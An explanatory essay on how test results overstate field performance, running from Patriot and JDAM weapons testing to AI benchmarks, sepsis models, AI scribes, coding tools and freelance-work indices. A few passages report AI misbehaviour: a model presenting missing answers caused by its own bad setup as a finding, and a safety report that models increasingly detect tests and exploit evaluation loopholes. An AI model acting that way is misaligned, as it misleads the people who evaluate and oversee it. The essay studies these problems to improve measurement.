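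Estimates of the success rate of the Patriot, a missile the Army used to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, fell each time reviewers asked for better evidence. The Patriot's project manager judged it successful against 70 percent of the Scuds. In April 1992 GAO told Congress that the two main documents behind this assessment did not support it. GAO's September review, also titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, in only about 9 percent of cases. Another 16 percent had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The true success rate could have been higher than 9 percent, since the Army had not collected the data needed to measure it. The Patriot's critics also lacked good data. Theodore Postol, a professor of science and security policy, argued from television footage that Patriots had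 destroyed no Scud warheads, but experts told GAO that such footage was not a reliable way to count hits and misses.

### Satellite-guided bombs

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Its specification allowed a CEP of 13 meters. Defense Industry Daily's *JDAM* reports that 22 early production weapons were tested, and that all worked, with a CEP of 10.3 meters. The Department of Defense's *JDAM December 2018 SAR* (2019), a progress report, gives a CEP of 5 meters when the bomb receives GPS signals. The kit also works in bad weather, which had stopped nearly a fifth of the F-117's planned strikes in 1991.

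With a good GPS signal, a JDAM should not miss its coordinates by much more in combat than in a test, because the bomb corrects for wind and for errors at release, and the crew does not have to fly straight while it falls. The main new danger is jamming. Without GPS, the bomb has to rely on its motion sensors alone, and the official CEP rises to just under 30 meters. By the formula used for the wartime bombers, a bomb aimed at a target with a radius of 10 meters has a 94 percent chance of a direct hit if the CEP is 5 meters, but only about a 7 percent chance if it is 30. A large warhead would still damage many targets that it narrowly missed.

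Those figures measure how far the bombs land from their coordinates, which may be wrong. In May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs worked properly, but planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. According to *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a later version of the kit added a laser seeker, partly so that crews could mark a target directly and avoid errors in its recorded position.

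Human error remained a problem for the laser version too. In a 2012 assessment, DOT&E found that the hardware had worked in 46 of 47 tests, or 98 percent, but overall reliability was only 77 percent because of three operator errors and one large, unexplained miss. Including the hardware failure, there were five failures. Five failures in 47 tests would give a reliability of 89 percent, so the 77 percent probably comes from a smaller set of tests; 17 successes in 22 would fit.

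### An independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals, including prominent ones over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). DOT&E's director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, not to the service buying the weapon.

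The office oversees operational testing, in which military users try out a weapon under realistic conditions. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check whether the weapon meets its specifications. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, points out that a weapon can meet every specification and still be of little use in combat. The Navy's trials of the Norden bombsight at Dahlgren were developmental. An operational test would have sent ordinary crews in formation through broken cloud to find an unfamiliar factory.

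The JDAM illustrates the difference. All 22 early production weapons had worked. After operational tests that ended in August 2000, however, DOT&E judged the 2,000-pound version effective but "not operationally suitable", citing problems with reliability, storage containers and the time needed to plan missions. It still thought the bomb accurate and flexible enough to put into service. The laser version scored 98 percent for hardware reliability and 77 percent overall, which suggests how large the difference can be, though these figures come from a single weapon.

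In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, saying they would remove redundant and nonessential work and save $300 million a year. The order reduced the office's civilian positions to 30, from 126 authorized and 106 filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staffing had partly recovered by January 2026, when the office had 45 civilian positions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

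The number of weapons programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes part of the drop to programs that had finished testing, merged or ended. But the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, and its staff feared that the military services could use the fast track to avoid required tests.

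Staff also told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. When the office's contract support stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts had made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its work.

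The public can also see less of the office's findings. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, but by July 31 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to restore them. POGO has put copies in its online archive.

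## How large is the gap for AI systems?

A sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals did far worse in an independent study than its developer had reported. Its replacement has done about as well as reported. Both comparisons use the same measure for the developer's test and for hospital patients, much as analysts compared bombers' misses on the range and in combat. Such studies are rare for AI, so researchers more often have to compare a test score or a sales claim with a different outcome, such as the time doctors spend writing notes. For the newest general-purpose models, the best evidence comes from tests that researchers have built from real work. In July 2026, the best model on one of these tests completed 15.8 percent of a set of paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

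### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Treatment works best when it starts early, so hospitals want software that warns staff before the illness is obvious. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert.

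Developers usually grade such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve shows what share of patients with sepsis the model flags and what share of other patients it flags by mistake. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a model that ranks every patient with sepsis above every patient without it gets 1.

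Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review that compares the expected benefits of AI tools with measured ones, reports that the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis at a working alert threshold.

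The drop is larger than it looks, because a useless model already scores 0.5. Suppose that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers d standard deviations apart. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Epic's figures imply that the curves were 1.0 to 1.35 standard deviations apart, while the Michigan figure implies 0.47. By this measure, the model separated the two groups a third to a half as well as Epic had reported. In clear weather, American bomber crews missed by about twice as much as they had on the prewar range. The two losses are therefore roughly similar, although a standard deviation of risk scores is not equivalent to a distance on the ground.

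Part of the loss came from a disagreement over who had sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise and did not capture what mattered to patients or hospitals. Epic and the researchers therefore calculated the same statistic from different lists of cases. A bombing analyst would face the same problem if the range staff and the photographic interpreters measured from different aiming points.

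Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. The lower figure is slightly worse than chance, and the upper one matches the best that Epic reported. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The 0.63 figure is the best known because it came from a large study of a popular product, but a hospital with healthier patients could have seen little or no shortfall.

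### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores the software produced during ordinary care. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that AUROCs at the company's three test sites were 0.83 to 0.86. AUROCs at the four outside health systems were 0.82 to 0.92, with one just below Epic's range, one within it and two above it.

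For their other measurements, Wong and colleagues set each health system's alert threshold so that the model would flag 60 percent of the included sepsis cases. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of all sepsis cases the model would have flagged if the excluded cases had counted as misses.

| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
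|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The excluded patients had met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in that period because they are too variable. That is sensible advice for running the software, and staff may well have recognized many of these patients without it. But an estimate of how many sepsis cases the software will catch has to include them. The trainers had similarly left AZON bombs with dead radios out of their hit rate.

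A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms, because most patients never develop sepsis. Among 1,000 of the Michigan stays, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of those. It also flagged 17 percent of the other 959, or about 163, so seven in eight alarms were false. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but because sepsis was rarer there, four in five of its alarms were false.

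Wong and colleagues obtained lower figures when they evaluated each 15-minute score separately instead of each hospital stay. For predicting sepsis within the next four hours, the model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, and sepsis followed only 2 to 4 percent of the scores above the threshold. Epic's AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 are comparable with the whole-stay figures of 0.82 to 0.92 only if Epic also evaluated whole stays.

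Hospitals also want a warning before doctors have noticed anything. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. So the good results did not depend on the model relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Wong and colleagues suspected that the first version, which used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, had this weakness.

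The second version probably held up for two reasons. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of the illness, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues also used Sepsis-3, so this time the developer and the outside testers used the same definition. All four health systems had also tuned the model on records of their own past patients before using it, so it might do worse at a hospital that skipped this step. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold.

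The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four health systems and did worse than the second at every one. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Watson for Oncology

In the 2010s IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Researchers usually tested it by concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation agreed with the hospital's own specialists. Lobentanzer reports that IBM publicized concordance as high as 96 percent for lung cancer. A later Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9 percent.

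The Korean figure depends on what counts as agreement. Watson labeled some treatments "for consideration", and counting those as agreement raised the figure to 65.8 percent. For patients aged 70 and over, agreement was about 20 percent. Lobentanzer attributes some of the disagreement to local guidelines, patients' ages and which drugs the health system would pay for.

These figures are weaker evidence of a gap than the sepsis results. The measure is the same, but the disease, country and hospital all changed, and "as high as" suggests that IBM picked its best result. Concordance also does not show whether Watson or the doctors were right. A Korean doctor who rejected an expensive drug because the patient could not get it reimbursed may have given better advice than Watson. If Watson and the doctors had made the same mistake, it would have counted as a success.

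### Time saved by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved clinicians an average of five minutes per encounter. Lobentanzer compares this claim with a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to DAX, to a rival called Nabla or to their usual methods. Each group had about 24,000 encounters.

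Physicians in the Nabla group spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than those without a scribe (95 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 17.2 percent). The DAX group spent 1.7 percent less, but the interval ran from 9.4 percent less to 5.9 percent more, so the difference could easily have been chance.

These are averages over all visits, but the physicians used the scribes in only 30 to 34 percent of them, and about 15 percent of physicians given a scribe never used it. If Nabla had no effect on the other visits, it must have cut note-writing time by roughly 30 percent in the visits where doctors used it. The 30 percent figure is useful to a doctor deciding whether to switch the scribe on, but a hospital that has to buy a license for every doctor would get the 9.5 percent average reduction.

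In another study, which compared 99 DAX users with similar colleagues, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. A five-minute saving would have left 18 seconds per patient, so Microsoft's figure must either cover more than documentation time or come from doctors who had been spending much longer on their notes. Lobentanzer thinks Microsoft was describing wider effects on the working day. If so, the trials do not exactly refute the claim, but a buyer who expected five minutes less paperwork per patient would still be disappointed. The DAX users also spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work may only have moved to the evening.

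A before-and-after study of a third scribe, Abridge, found that 332 physicians cut their average time per note by 57 seconds, from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. But by the end, the scribe was producing only 15 percent of the notes. If the average covers every note, the scribe would have had to save more than six minutes on each note it produced, which is more than the 5.1 minutes an average note took before. Either the average covers a narrower set of notes or something else also made the physicians faster.

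Doctors' own impressions of how much time they save are a poor substitute for measurement. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5 percent believed that they were spending less time on documentation, but those who believed it were no more likely than the others to have measurably saved time. Their reports were sincere but unreliable, like those of the bomber crews who came home sure that they had found Essen.

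Still, documentation time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10 percentage points by which doctors increased their use of the scribe. If that relationship held from no use to constant use, the saving would be five minutes per hour, or less than two minutes per patient for a doctor who sees three patients an hour.

### Programmers' speed

The most widely quoted field result for AI coding tools is now well out of date. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but it increased that time by 19 percent, so tasks done with AI took over 50 percent longer than they had predicted. Afterward they still believed that AI had cut their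 time by 20 percent. Economists had forecast a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

These numbers compare a forecast with a result and don't involve benchmark scores. The nearest thing to a proving-ground test is an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which freelancers all wrote the same basic web server. Those who had the tool finished 56 percent faster, with a wide confidence interval of 21 to 89 percent. They estimated their own gain at only about 35 percent.

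So AI made programmers much faster on a short, self-contained exercise and slower on their own mature projects. The 56% speedup and the 19% slowdown are not directly comparable, because the tools, people and tasks all differed. Lobentanzer points out that the less experienced freelancers gained the most, while METR had deliberately recruited people who had little to learn about their own code. The METR trial also had only 16 participants, so it is weak evidence about programmers in general.

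Two larger field experiments found moderate gains. At Microsoft, developers assigned to use Copilot completed 12.9 to 21.8 percent more pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, each week. At Accenture, the gain was 7.5 to 8.7 percent. Both estimates are imprecise because many developers did not use the tool they had been assigned. Pull request counts also do not measure code quality. One security analysis flagged problems in 32.8 percent of the Copilot-generated Python snippets it examined and 24.5 percent of the JavaScript snippets. But programmers working without AI also write insecure code, and another study found that Copilot repeated known weaknesses less often than they did.

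METR's 19 percent slowdown is not a reliable guide to current tools. In early 2026, METR said that developers were probably getting more help from AI than a year before. It could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because some developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment. If AI helped most on those tasks, the experiment would understate its value.

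### Frontier models at a research organization

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, tested the leading models on work its own staff do, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe grading the output against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. This round of tests, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

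The two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean doing 65 percent of the job, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. The researchers would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

A write-up that misses a single requirement can mislead its readers, however well the rest is done. In one task that Astra failed, it ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

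The November results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) give the most direct comparison between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

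The index was therefore a poor guide to which of the two leading models would do better at Epoch. It was more useful for tracking one company's models over time. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 on the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record 174 for Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, the Fable models gained 17 points on real work over the same few weeks.

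Such differences are uncertain because the set of tasks is small. With 11 tasks, a model that improved from complete failure to complete success on just one would gain nine points on its average. Epoch's tasks also come from a single employer that specializes in research about AI, so the results may not carry over to other workplaces, such as an accounting firm.

Epoch's choice of tasks can also make the gap look wider, because a test that leaves out tasks models can already do will always show them falling short, even as they take over more of the work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the charting task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a perfect score, a 65 percent average would have risen to about 68.

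### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the set contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each model's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

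When the index came out in late 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 success rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 (20) and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5 (15). If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, the margin of error on Fable's result is four to five percentage points either way. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

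The Decoder reports 16.1 percent for Fable, which no whole number of successes out of 240 can produce. The same 38 successes out of 236 projects rounds to 16.1 percent, so an earlier count may have left out four projects.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from a better harness. The testers gave each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second copy of the model acted as a critic and sent work back for revision. The testers wanted to measure the most the models could do, so a customer who types a single request into a chatbot should expect worse results.

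A customer would also pay for the failed attempts. The testers allowed Fable up to $150 of computing per project. If every project had used the full amount, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes, compared with the freelancers' average price of $600. Most attempts probably cost well under the limit, so the true figure is lower, but the customer would also have to pay someone to identify the successes.

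The Center for AI Safety tried to hand that job to another AI system. It built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until it agreed with the human judges' overall acceptance rate of 3.3 percent for four earlier models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
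|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one case GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, while the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file and looking at it. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its estimates of how much work a client would accept were wrong by a factor of two to three. A company that published only the automated figures would have overstated its product's performance on the same answers by about as much as the worst sepsis estimate.

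The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the human professional had needed increased. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A buyer therefore cannot predict from the length of a job whether a model can do it.

#### Benchmarks of office work

The same models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which supplies data for training and testing AI, lists scores on the public GDPval tasks beside scores on similar new tasks it has kept private.

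| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private tasks | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

Opus 4.8 leads Fable 5 on the public tasks, but Fable 5 leads on the private tasks and succeeds almost twice as often on the freelance projects. Anyone who chose between them by the public score would have picked the model that did worse on unseen work. Mercor has an interest in showing that its private tasks are worth paying for, but the freelance index, which other people ran, ranks the two models in the same order as the private tasks.

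The freelance projects are different and harder, with more video, 3D design and sound, so it would be a mistake to conclude that four-fifths of Fable's ability disappears outside the test. They are also still a test, because no client was waiting for the result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and judged that the tasks in each were well defined and fairly self-contained. They expected rising scores to go along with real usefulness, but thought that even a high score would not show that a model could do a whole job, which starts with finding out what the client wants.

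A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Its main concern is that testers could miss a dangerous ability before a model's release. Ordinary performance also becomes harder to forecast, because a model that recognizes a test could do either better or worse in it than in real use.

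### Comparing the results

| System | Test result or claim | Result in use or on real work | Same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.47–0.83 across outside studies | Yes, but with different definitions of sepsis |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Yes |
| Watson for Oncology | Up to 96% agreement with doctors | 48.9%, or 65.8% on a looser definition | Yes, but for different cancers |
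| DAX scribe | 5 minutes saved per encounter | No clear effect in a trial; about 46 seconds per patient in a cohort study | No |
| AI coding tools, up to early 2025 | 56% faster on a set exercise | 19% slower on developers' own projects | No, because the tasks differed |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly tied on a benchmark index | 82% and 65% of Epoch's requirements | No |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% on public GDPval tasks | 15.8% of freelance projects | No |

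These rows can't be meaningfully averaged because they use different measures. AUROC is a probability with a floor of 0.5, while the other rows measure minutes, working speed, agreement with doctors and finished projects. Even two percentages in the same row can describe different tasks. A bombing analyst could divide the combat miss by the practice miss and get a ratio that applied to the next raid, at least in similar weather. Among the AI systems, only the sepsis models and Watson allow a similar comparison. The cleanest one, for the second sepsis model, shows no loss.

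The choice of examples also makes the gap look more consistent than it may be. Researchers have more reason to check products they already suspect, and journals and newspapers have more reason to report that a popular product failed than that it worked as advertised. If field results matched test results on average, and the differences followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a reviewer who collected only the shortfalls would still find an average shortfall of 8 points.

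Lobentanzer set out to measure shortfalls and concluded that they were "directionally consistent" across software and medicine. But his evidence includes an exception, the Copilot trial in which programmers gained more than they had expected. For medical predictions, he relied on the first Epic model and Watson. His manuscript is dated February 25, 2026, two days before Wong and colleagues published results for the second Epic model that would have weakened his conclusion.

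## How does the choice of test conditions raise AI scores?

Testers can change an AI system's score a great deal without changing the system. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4LLM*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 one try at each of 100 programming tasks, and it wrote correct code for 46. Given ten rounds, with its errors shown after each, it succeeded on all 100. Scores also rise when the tasks are easier than real work or the model has already seen the answers. Some conditions lower scores, such as grading scripts that reject correct answers.

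Much of the best recent evidence comes from experiments with kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Researchers can check and time kernels automatically, so they can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. The effects may be much larger or smaller in work that needs human judgment.

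### Short tasks that a script can grade

Benchmark designers favor short, precisely specified tasks with automatic grading because these are easy to repeat and let them grade every system the same way. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases of AI systems that did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. In one, code generators that scored well on automated tests left security weaknesses in nearly 40 percent of their solutions. A program can pass such tests by giving the right output and still be easy to attack. Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures, so their collection cannot show how common such failures are.

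Agarwal, Garg and Singhal's *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) measured how much the choice of tasks can matter, using KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 51 of 56 single-operation problems, and 22 of those kernels ran faster than the best standard version, with a median speedup of 1.235 times.

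KernelBench counts every operation equally, but a working AI system spends most of its time on a few of them. The saving on the whole system depends on how much of its running time an operation takes up:

time saved = share of running time × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

The two language models that Agarwal and colleagues profiled spent 80 to 86 percent of their answering time in routines that experts had already optimized. A faster kernel for some other operation could therefore save very little time. The third system in the table below is a recommender, which picks products or posts to show a user.

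| System | Share of time that new kernels could reduce | Projected time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | 16.8% | 1.2% |
| Recommender | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The projections for the language models assume that 37 percent of the new kernels bring the median speedup of 1.235 times and the rest bring none. Agarwal and colleagues' table lists gains of 1.3 and 2.5 percent for these two models, but those figures seem to be based on the larger speedups that GPT-5.6 achieved on the recommender's operations. Their summary puts the gain for language models at roughly 1 percent, which agrees with the lower projections. The benchmark score was accurate, but a company that expected its language model to run 1.235 times as fast would hardly notice the gain.

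Automatic grading can also inflate the score itself. KernelBench accepts a kernel's output if every number is within about 0.01 of the correct one, at the precision used in these tests. On four of the 60 original problems, the correct numbers were all so small that a kernel could pass by outputting only zeros. One kernel appeared to run 283 times as fast as the standard version because it filled in only 0.3 percent of its output. The researchers investigated because that speed was physically impossible. A more plausible false speedup of 1.741 times stood as their best result for two days. They then dropped the four problems and rechecked every claimed speedup with stricter tests.

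### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, as when bomber crews who had practiced in clear skies met cloud and flak. Agarwal and colleagues produced one by changing only the programming language an open model had to use, while keeping the problems, hardware and grading the same. The model solved 10.7 percent of the problems in Triton, a language for writing kernels, and none in CUDA C++, an older alternative. About 80 percent of the CUDA failures were errors in the setup code around the kernel, so the model seldom got as far as the calculation. A company that tested the model in Triton and then used it on CUDA code would have greatly overestimated its performance.

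A model's score also depends on the mix of problems in the test. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, another open model, solved 17 of the 56 problems when it had three rounds, but none of the eight that involved convolution, an operation common in image recognition. If it had the same 30 percent chance on every problem, it would fail all eight about 6 percent of the time, so this result alone could be bad luck. But none of the three open models solved a convolution problem in any experiment. GPT-5.6 solved seven of the eight, close to its overall rate. Changing the mix of problems can therefore sharply lower one model's score while barely affecting another's, and nobody could predict which from the overall averages.

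A shift can also raise the score. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new problems based on recommenders. GPT-5.6 beat the standard version on five, a slightly higher share than before, and the median speedup rose to 1.552 times. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the benchmark had not overstated what the model could do on this new kind of problem.

Field cases are usually harder than test cases because test designers throw out problems that are ambiguous or lack a clear answer. Test scores therefore usually overstate field performance, though by how much varies from one user to the next. The first Epic sepsis model did much better at some hospitals than at others, so a single published figure could have been too high for one hospital and too low for another.

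### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose that a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those from memory. If it would solve 60 percent of the remaining questions, it scores 68 percent:

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × success rate on unseen questions

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models had to repair 500 real faults in open-source programs. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. The original repairs were on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, citing leaked answers and faulty grading (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

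The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced some of the original repairs from memory, which is a sign of contamination. A programmer can usually fix a fault in many ways, with different names and a different layout, so a model that produces the original text was almost certainly trained on it. However, a model that cannot reproduce a repair may still have learned from it which file to change.

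Fresh questions give a better idea of how much familiar material has raised a score. On Mercor's private office tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26 points lower than on the public ones, and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points lower. The private tasks may have been harder, which would lower both scores but would not obviously explain why Opus 4.8's score fell twice as much. The difference is a reason to suspect that Opus 4.8 had gained more from familiar material, though the two models may also have different strengths.

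#### Faulty grading scripts

The other problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified pushed scores down. Some grading scripts rejected correct repairs because they required details that the task description did not mention. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, which is 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full 500. The Decoder mistakenly applies the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark, as a minimum. The tasks OpenAI did not audit could include more flawed ones, but their scripts are less likely to reject correct repairs, because o3 passed them consistently.

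Contamination and faulty grading can partly offset each other's effect on a score. If a grading script requires a detail that appears only in the original repair, a model that remembers the repair will pass, while one that solves the problem independently will fail. If all 82 flawed tasks were like this, a model with no memory of the answers could score at most about 84 percent, however good it was at programming. Increases above that level would be evidence that a model remembered more of the answers.

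OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Less than five months later, in July, it published an audit of that benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A broken task can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, so the estimate does not show whether scores were too high or too low. With so many broken tasks, a difference of a few points between two models may have little to do with programming ability.

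*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish leakage checks, audit results, any hidden requirements in the grading, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it would show readers the effect of a leak. In the example above, it would be 60 percent instead of 68.

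### Retries, tools and feedback

Zeng and colleagues changed the harness, the setup around the model, by varying the number of tries and whether the model saw its errors. The figures below count the tasks, out of 100, for which each model produced at least one correct kernel.

| Model | One try | Ten separate tries | Ten rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 75 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
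| GLM-5 | 58 | 87 | 100 |

With one try, the best of the three models scores 17 points higher than the worst. With feedback, all three get a perfect score, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Besides passing, the kernels were supposed to be faster than the standard code, but with ten rounds of feedback, GPT-5.4's kernels were on average no faster.

These scores may overstate the models' usefulness to customers who can't supply the same feedback. In this case a customer could supply it, because the original code shows the correct output. A lawyer who asks for a contract has no such reference and would have to find the mistakes by reading.

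#### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance of success on one try. If the tries are independent, the chances over k tries are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

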